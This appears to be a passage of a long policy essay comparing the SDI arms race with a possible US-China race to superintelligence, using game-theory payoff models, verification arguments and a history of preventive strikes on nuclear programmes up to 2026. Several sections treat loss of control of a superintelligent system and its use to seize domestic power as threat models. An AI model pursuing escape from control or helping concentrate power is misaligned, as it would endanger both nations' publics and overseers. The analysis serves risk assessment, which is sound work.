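The Soviet Union also made its missiles harder to destroy on the ground. It began deploying the truck-mounted Topol missile in 1985. Development had started in the 1970s, so SDI cannot have been the original reason, but the anti-SDI work did contribute to a successor, Topol-M, which Russia put in silos in 1997 and on trucks in 2006. Moscow kept most of the other countermeasures as plans to use if arms talks failed or Washington left the 1972 treaty. Podvig thinks these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their forces.

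### Did SDI bring Moscow to the table?

According to one view, SDI drew the Soviet Union into a technological race it could not afford, and so pushed it into concessions and eventual defeat. Gorbachev did make the programme a central issue at two summits and offered large arms cuts in return for limits on it. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes the programme played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

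Soviet documents don't support the strong version of this claim. Moscow agreed in November 1984 to return to arms talks, and it returned with much the same positions it had held in 1983. Few of its anti-SDI projects were new, and most never got beyond paper research, so they can't have added much to the burden on the economy. Shifting military resources to civilian uses did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. Podvig (2013) called SDI a distraction that undermined disarmament "every step of the way".

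The evidence that SDI obstructed an agreement is better, since the Reykjavik talks collapsed over it. The obstruction was partly temporary. In 1987 Moscow dropped its objections and, that December, signed a treaty with the United States that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. In 1991 the two countries agreed to cut their strategic forces. Neither treaty went nearly as far as the proposals at Reykjavik.

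A weaker version of the first view is still plausible. Soviet leaders feared that they could not restrain their own defence industry if SDI continued, which gave them another reason to settle with Washington. Kataev's papers are better evidence of what the industry proposed than of what Gorbachev privately feared. Even if SDI was a useful bargaining chip, Reagan would not trade it. A government that believes its project will bring safety has little reason to give it up, even when the other side makes its best offer.

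### The treaty withdrawal and Russia's new weapons

In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying he wanted protection from terrorists and from small attacks by hostile states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia renounced START II, an agreement not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But the two presidents had signed another treaty to reduce deployed warheads three weeks earlier, so the withdrawal did not stop all cuts. The United States later installed 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a large Russian attack.

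Russia responded slowly. In February 2004 it tested a gliding warhead that the Soviet Union had begun developing in 1987 to counter SDI, and presented it as an answer to the new American defences. In 2018 Putin unveiled a finished glider, Avangard, along with a nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. He blamed all of them on the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

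Poseidon avoids a missile shield by travelling underwater. Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026) gives its length as 24 metres and its reported range as 10,000 kilometres. Putin has boasted that it can evade radars and interceptors, according to El Español's *El nuevo submarino nuclear de Rusia* (2026). The Khabarovsk, the first submarine of the class designed to carry Poseidon, began sea trials in August 2026, six years after it was due to enter service.

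Poseidon adds little to Russia's ability to retaliate, because Russia's ordinary missiles could already overwhelm 44 interceptors. It makes more sense as a hedge against a much larger shield, and perhaps as a project its designers wanted anyway. It also complicates arms control, since New START's limits covered missiles and bombers but not torpedoes.

### Golden Dome

The larger shield is now official American policy. In January 2025 Trump ordered a system, later named Golden Dome, to defend against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a more modest plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing equipment to stop a small attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders,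 and by 2035 it would add lasers and other new technology.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system meeting Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts for space-based interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

Funding for Golden Dome is less certain. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft in *Defense, 2027* provides $9.4 billion, about $8.1 billion less than the administration wanted, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The programme's deputy director said in November that work was continuing with 2026 funds, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

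Protecting American leaders from a surprise attack could be stabilising, because it would make American retaliation more certain while leaving American cities exposed to Russian retaliation. But Beijing and Moscow have responded to Golden Dome's larger aim. In a joint statement in May 2026, Xi and Putin called the project "an obvious threat to strategic stability" and objected to plans to destroy missiles even before launch, according to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*. Guetlein's narrower description did not end the complaints, and in October a Russian diplomat warned that Washington would soon put weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026). China has more cause than Russia to worry about a limited shield, since far fewer of its warheads might survive a first strike.

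Talks have barely begun. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first at the Shenzhen meeting in November. But the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no reason to expect formal arms control talks, and that it would be rash to define stability by nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

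### From missile shields to AI

Soviet planners largely ignored the speech announcing SDI until the programme had an organisation and its scale was clear. Moscow then approved its response, years before the United States had anything to deploy. Chinese planners may similarly discount an American commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AI and react more to budgets, chip purchases and secret facilities.

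Chinese leaders would also have good reason to work around an American lead in AI, since decoys and similar precautions don't depend on matching it. But Soviet engineers had an easier task because they knew what they had to defeat. Any laser needs time to burn through a missile, so a faster engine, which shortens the time available, helps against all of them. A superintelligence might find a weakness anywhere in a nuclear force, and China could not design a specific countermeasure to an unknown method. Copying the American project would also be more attractive than copying SDI was, because advanced AI has civilian uses that an orbiting laser lacks. China would want it even if Chinese leaders thought the military threat exaggerated.

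A missile shield also has a single purpose and parts that other countries can observe. Gorbachev could propose confining SDI to the laboratory because a defence that stayed there could not stop a missile. The same restriction would offer much less protection against AI, because a dangerous capability could first appear in the laboratory, for example in a model built for medical research.

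## The argument that a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Superintelligence could endanger its builders, unlike a working American missile shield, which would have threatened the Soviet Union but not the United States. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing to build superintelligence also imply that the race is too dangerous to run. They don't try to settle how hard superintelligence would be to control.

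### The premises and the three dangers

The argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage to the first state that built it, even over nuclear powers. If that were false, there would be much less to win. The second is that states know about this advantage and act rationally to protect their survival. Without this premise, there would be no reason to expect China to race.

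Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage could be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which many specialists doubt it could do. If both conditions hold, a state would have to survive three dangers to win the race.

The first danger is war. If an American project could end China's ability to retaliate, Chinese leaders might prefer a limited war to losing their deterrent. They could attack data centres and chip factories with malware or conventional missiles and hope that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but its electricity use, suppliers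 and staff would probably give it away. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Preventing China from stealing the model would protect the American lead but give China more reason to attack.

The premises give China a motive to attack, but before attacking, China would also have to know which sites mattered and believe that the fighting would stay limited. The sudden jump in capability that the argument depends on would make an attack harder to time. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to force, but a war game is only weak evidence of how real governments would act.

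The second danger is loss of control, meaning that people could no longer constrain what the system did. If superintelligence could overwhelm any army, as the first premise holds, losing control of it would be as catastrophic for the rival as for the state that built it. Both governments therefore have a stake in the safety of both projects.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that loss of control becomes more likely if the premises hold. Very fast progress would leave little time to develop new safeguards, and existing ones might fail on much more capable systems. The argument also assumes that AI would not speed up safety research as much as everything else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives some reasons to accept this. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.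 Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop when a system fails them.

The third danger is the concentration of power at home. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the public as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. This conclusion depends on how many people must cooperate before anyone can use the system, and on whether they would refuse an unlawful order. The American officials who controlled the first atomic bombs did not use them to take over the country, but atomic bombs are of little use for governing, whereas AI could do the work of police, censors and administrators.

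### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

These dangers are good reasons to think a race would leave both countries worse off than mutual restraint, but that alone doesn't show that either country should hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would also be better off if neither raced, yet each does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other holds back, and races only because it fears the other will.

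The two situations differ in whether racing alone is better for a country than mutual restraint. In the matrix below, which gives the value of each outcome to one of two identical countries, racing alone is worse.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *t* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 4*t* + 1(1 − *t*), or 1 + 3*t*, and racing is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or 2 + *t*. Restraint is the better choice once *t* exceeds 50 per cent. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3*t*, one point more than restraint, however much the state trusts its rival.

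Katzke and Futerman use a matrix that makes restraint look easier, in which mutual restraint scores 10 and mutual racing scores 1. Two entries in their table seem to be swapped, because as printed they would make restraint the best choice even against a rival that was racing. With those entries corrected to match their text, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to hold back. They conclude that even far from perfect verification could support an agreement. The threshold is low because they score mutual restraint at 10, so it is only as reliable as their estimate of how much worse racing is.

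### What racing alone is worth

The value of racing alone depends on the chance of disaster. Suppose winning safely is worth 5, disaster is worth −5, and a country racing alone wins unless disaster strikes. If the chance of disaster is *q*, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 5 − 10*q*. This falls below 4, the value of mutual restraint, once *q* exceeds 10 per cent.

If the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, racing alone is worth 3, as in the matrix. The matrix's values of 2 and 1 also follow if losing safely is worth 2.5, two racers are equally likely to win, and the risk of disaster is the same whether one country races or both do. Under these assumptions, how much a country must trust the other before it should hold back depends heavily on that risk.

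| Chance of disaster | Value of racing alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | No chance is high enough |
| 15% | 3.5 | 68% |
| 20% | 3 | 50% |
| 40% | 1 | 20% |

The severity of the disaster matters as much as its likelihood. If the disaster were worth −95, the value of racing alone would fall below 4 at a risk of just 1 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree on the technical risk and still disagree about whether to race, because one of them thought defeat was nearly as bad as extinction.

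Fear of disaster gives a country less reason to hold back once its rival is already racing. An American pause would not protect Americans from a Chinese system that escaped control, so racing is still the better response in this example at any risk short of certainty, unless a second racer makes disaster more likely. If the risk with one racer is 20 per cent, the risk with two would have to exceed about 31 per cent before holding back became the better response.

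Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a cautious government could still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, it goes ahead because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. If it thought domination only half as bad, and expected China to keep control of its system, the two risks would be equal. An agreement that made a Chinese project less likely would then make holding back the less risky choice.

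### The RAND models

Two papers published by RAND analyze the question more formally. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume two identical countries with the same beliefs. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between normal development and a faster approach that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives *A*. The other receives *B*, and both lose *c* if either has accelerated. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of developing AGI first is *x*, which is below one half.

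A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a coordination game with the same structure as a trust dilemma. For instance, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2, so *c* must exceed 2 for mutual restraint to be stable. Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases, because a country whose rival has accelerated bears *c* whether or not it accelerates too.

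A second version lets the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI, with smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. Suppose accelerating offers a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, restraint is worthwhile if it yields only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50 per cent, it must yield 1 more. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems distant, but governments also feel the least need for one then.

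Root (2026) reaches a bleaker result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In a single round of the model, the United States and China both choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The two RAND papers therefore disagree about repetition, since repeated rounds can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues if caution brings enough benefit along the way. However, Root finds that cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

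Neither result predicts what the United States and China will do, because the researchers chose the payoffs. The models are more useful for showing which beliefs would have to change for the outcome to change. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries may differ in their payoffs and perceptions of the risks.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race in which one country can be ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. Both countries pause if both consider the catastrophe bad enough, and both race if neither does, especially if they are nearly level. In intermediate cases, pausing may depend on the countries trusting each other, or the leader may pause while the country behind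 keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

The last possibility counts against the claim that a large American lead would allow more time for safety work. If Chinese leaders were less worried than American ones about losing control of AI, an American pause could encourage them to speed up. Persuading them that the danger was real might then do more for both countries' safety than extending the American lead by a few months.

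### Doubts about the prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, then question that assumption. Power might depend on the size of the gap between two countries' AI capabilities rather than on who crosses a threshold first. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also argue that the leader would have to stop rivals from stealing or sabotaging its models, and they think current security can't do this.

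Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument in a series of game-theory matrices. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side in every matrix. At first, racing alone is worth 4, mutual racing 2, and restraint while the other side races 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, and racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about the prize, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

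That is true only in the strict sense. By their numbers, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival shows restraint, and better if the rival races. Any doubt about the rival's restraint would therefore make racing the better choice. Their reasoning also supports raising the value of losing, which they leave at 0, because they say losing would be much less frightening without a decisive advantage. If that value rose above 1, restraint would be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did.

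The doubts also weaken the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, since China has less reason to fight over a project that can't disarm it. The two papers make a good case against racing for complete dominance, which would be either very dangerous or impossible to achieve. They say less about a government that wants a large but limited lead, with most of the economic benefits and little risk of provoking a war. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, although a foreign government might struggle to tell the two apart.

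If the United States races to superintelligence because it assumes China is racing, it could also persuade Beijing that it has to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Their assessment predates the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force, whose official language gives Beijing more reason to worry.

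### Leaders and citizens

All these models assume that a country has a single set of values. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power at home as a danger, but the people who would hold that power could see it as a benefit. Suppose citizens value a safe victory at 5, as before, while their leader values it at 9 because it would also secure the leader's own position. With disaster still at −5, racing alone is worth 9 − 14*q* to the leader. At a 20 per cent risk that comes to 6.2, well above the 4 from mutual restraint. The citizens' trust dilemma is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for their leader, who would keep racing until the risk passed about 36 per cent.

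Some polling suggests that the American public is cautious about superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 per cent said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll also found caution. Public opinion on a distant technology may still have little influence on a president who hears in a classified briefing that China is six months from success.

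Leaders could also care more about being ahead than about being safe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, any country that pauses alone becomes less secure, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma again. However, the definition has no term for catastrophe, so it describes leaders who ignore the danger but doesn't show that they would be right to ignore it. A leader who lost control of the system would not benefit from having beaten China with it. Some rulers might also fear that the project's managers could use the system to replace them.

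### Whether anyone could verify restraint

An agreement is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if each side can catch the other cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which keeping a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country. Secretly restarting development is worth 3.2 if it goes unnoticed and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and restarts too. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent. At that level, roughly two in three attempts to cheat would still succeed, so the agreement would hold only if neither side tried.

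Inspections must become more demanding as a pause goes on, because both countries keep acquiring chips. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it cheated on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. Inspectors would have less time to detect the cheating, so they would have to look more often. After about 19 months, the inspections would cost more than the agreement was worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so nearly equal countries would need much closer inspection. The payoffs are invented and the dates are not forecasts, but growing computing power would be a problem for any long pause.

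Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. A state might also refuse inspectors because they could learn its secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could largely avoid this problem. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and countries could keep these separate from the computers that run their military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further evidence. However, the visibility of the data centres would also help an attacker choose targets.

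Katzke and Futerman borrow their test for arms control from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that it works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian technology and when neither is deeply embedded in the wider economy or armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI as a whole fails this test, but they think superintelligence passes because it would look different from most civilian AI and nobody depends on it yet.

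Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. Their essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft, but someone inspecting an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it, which could expose business secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

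The two sides disagree partly about what an agreement would limit. Vaynman and Volpe focus mainly on separating military uses of AI from civilian ones. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to both, so an inspector could count chips and measure electricity without asking what a model was for. On this point Katzke and Futerman have the better argument, but they admit that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

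Their claim that nobody depends on superintelligence also applies less well to the systems just short of it, which are commercial products that companies and armed forces already use. To keep a safe distance from superintelligence, an agreement would have to restrict work that is valuable to both economies, and governments would be much less willing to open that work to foreign inspectors.

### A cartel of states and firms

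Vaynman and Volpe would make AI's military uses easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. They point out that governments have done this before, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened silos in remote places while the rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart.

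Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of the leading AI states and companies to set rules for military AI. Members would put cryptographic watermarks in their military AI, run it on separate networks or special chips, and make its decisions traceable for auditors. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the rules to buy advanced military AI from members, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from countries that import nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one or two governments could manage this alone. American chip restrictions did not prevent the Chinese company DeepSeek from building competitive models, and private companies control much of the technology.

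Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments are large customers and could buy only from members. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost it $600 million a year. AI companies might also prefer to help write the rules rather than leave them to governments.

Such a cartel could ease some nuclear fears. If China could see which American systems used AI to track missiles, it would have less reason to suspect every commercial model. But a watermark identifies only systems whose owners have agreed to mark them. To catch cheating, auditors would also have to examine unmarked systems, which would require the intrusive inspections that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse.

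The cartel also depends on assumptions that a national AI project would challenge. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading countries to stay roughly level and breakthroughs to remain fairly public. They say an agreement can work only if a secret lead would be short and of limited value, and if the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. A cartel could therefore work for companies selling similar models, but a government that expected superintelligence to let it disarm its enemies would have too much to gain by cheating.

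## Attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes, from China in the 1960s to Iran

A government that cannot trust an agreement may use force to try to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions between 1941 and the early 2010s on which states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Where the delay can be estimated, these attacks usually set programmes back by months or a few years. States have very rarely attacked the nuclear programme of a country that could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

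### China's bomb, 1963 to 1969

According to the National Security Archive (2001), John F. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending paramilitary teams against them, and his aides discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. Fuhrmann adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant military action.

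Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* describes a huge American intelligence effort, but knowledge of the programme was still patchy. Satellites and spy planes had found several of the main sites, but analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium. It used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which they thought was not yet producing any. In August 1964 they predicted that China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year, but it tested one on 16 October. A raid that summer might have destroyed the wrong plants and started a war with China without preventing the test.

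A State Department study of October 1963 also questioned whether stopping China's bomb was worth a war. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes its conclusion that even intercontinental missiles would not end the "basic asymmetry" between China and the United States. The study accepted that a bomb would help China deter an attack on its territory, but predicted that the practical problems would still be border wars and support for revolutionaries. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. The forecast held up fairly well, as China kept a small arsenal for decades and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

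By 1969 the Soviet Union was the one considering an attack. Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked over lunch how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Soviet engineers had helped design some of those sites before the two countries fell out, so the Soviets knew more about them than the Americans had. But China now had nuclear weapons, though a few dozen at most. None of its missiles could reach Moscow, but some could reach Soviet cities in the east, and Soviet generals also had to consider a long war against an enormous army.

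Moscow did not attack, and historians still argue over whether it was bluffing. But its threats led China's leaders to leave Beijing in October, put their forces on alert and agree to talks about the border. China's nuclear programme continued, and Mao began to look for an understanding with the United States.

### Osirak and Iraq's secret programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iranian aircraft had bombed the reactor the previous September but done only minor damage. Israel knew where the reactor was and what it looked like, but had to guess what Saddam Hussein would do with it. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said afterwards that Saddam would have produced "three, four, five bombs". But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium,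 and international inspectors were monitoring it.

Israel had little reason to fear Iraqi retaliation, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and its forces were committed to the war with Iran. American displeasure was a more realistic worry. The United States supported a United Nations resolution condemning the raid, but it delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft only briefly.

The raid ended Iraq's hopes for the Osirak reactor. But *Revisiting Osirak*, by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, uses new Iraqi sources to show that the attack also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Iraq had intended Osirak to build up expertise that it might later use with a more suitable reactor. After the raid, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed himself to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and Iraqi engineers were working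 on the weapon itself by 1987. They were close to being able to build one when the Gulf War interrupted them in 1991. American bombers missed some of the facilities that year because US officials did not know they existed.

Suppose a state needs *T* more years to build a bomb, an attack destroys *D* years of work, and the state then works *k* times as fast as before. It will finish in (*T* + *D*)/*k* years, so the attack delays the bomb only if *k* is less than 1 + *D*/*T*. A state that was six years from a bomb and lost three years of work would still finish on the original date if it worked one and a half times as fast, and sooner if it worked any faster.

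Iraq is hard to fit into this calculation because it had no date for a bomb before 1981 and still had none ten years later. Braut-Hegghammer stresses that the raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, uranium enrichment, and that the programme was so inefficient that ten times the resources produced much less than ten times the progress. Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam, who was at war with Iran, might have wanted a bomb anyway. Her evidence is strong on what Iraq did after the raid, but necessarily weaker on what it would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

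In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state that can already make its own nuclear material can rebuild faster, and its leaders have a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria fits the first half of this hypothesis. Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007, before it began operating, and the Syrian government bulldozed the ruins and apparently never tried again. In 2011, Braut-Hegghammer gave Iran as the example of an advanced state.

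### Sabotage at Natanz

The first major attack on Iran's enrichment programme used software. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, took over the industrial controllers at Natanz that ran the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. (The Belfer Center brief places this attack at Bushehr, which is a power station.) The worm sped up the rotors from about 1,064 revolutions a second to as many as 1,410, and at other times slowed them almost to a stop, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

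Whoever wrote the worm knew which controllers Iran used and how it had arranged its centrifuges. The attackers reportedly practised on machines of the same design, which would be much harder to do before an attack on a nuclear command network. Secrecy also limited the risk of retaliation, because for months Iran did not know it was under attack.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, probably because of the Stuxnet worm. Estimates of how long this delayed Iran's programme range from almost nothing to about two years. The low end looks more plausible, since Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, but it had planned to expand before Stuxnet, so this is poor evidence that sabotage provoked the growth. American officials blamed Iranian hackers for later attacks on American banks and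 the Saudi oil company Aramco, which suggests that Iran retaliated, but Stuxnet did not lead to war.

### The wars over Iran's programme, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attacks later that month, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attackers knew their targets unusually well, because inspectors had been visiting Iran's known plants and measuring its uranium for years.

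The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before it, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, about six months longer, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*. These figures measure how long Iran would take once it decided to build a bomb, so they do not fall simply because time passes. In May 2026, almost a year after the bombing, the estimate was still nine months to a year, which suggests that Iran had not made much progress towards a weapon.

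The attackers also lost track of the most important material, Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which was enough for ten bombs if enriched further. After the war Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), by February 2026 the IAEA was relying on commercial satellite pictures, and could see vehicles at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan but not what they were carrying. In November the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was.

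The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva ended without a deal, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. The Americans mostly targeted conventional forces. Israel hit several nuclear sites, but two months of war did not change the estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the remaining uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. The estimate may be too short, because Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists and nobody can be sure how well their successors would do.

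The United States and Israel knew that Iran could hit back with conventional weapons. In 2025 it fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. In 2026 it attacked Gulf states that hosted American forces and choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. The attackers accepted these risks, but might not have if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads.

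Many Iranian politicians have drawn that conclusion. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called a review of Iran's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity* adds that the clerics linked this to the threats against Iran's nuclear capabilities. El Comercio's *Crecen en Irán los llamados a desarrollar el arma nuclear* reports that 130 members of parliament had asked for a similar review in September, and that conservatives have wanted to revisit Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons since his death.

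These demands for a bomb don't prove that Iran is building one. The foreign ministry's spokesman said later in November that nobody had informed the ministry of any decision to leave the treaty, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Braut-Hegghammer's prediction that an attack could strengthen Iranian support for a weapon looks right so far. Whether Iran has sped up its nuclear work is unknown, partly because the attacks ended the inspections that would have shown it.

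### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran's retaliation in 2026 also hit targets with no obvious link to nuclear weapons. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the British defence institute RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

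Amazon divides each of its regions into separate zones so that one failure will not bring down the rest. The drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article also cites the Uptime Institute, which described the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the strikes disrupted about 60 cloud services. Customers in the region had trouble with banking, payments, taxis and food delivery.

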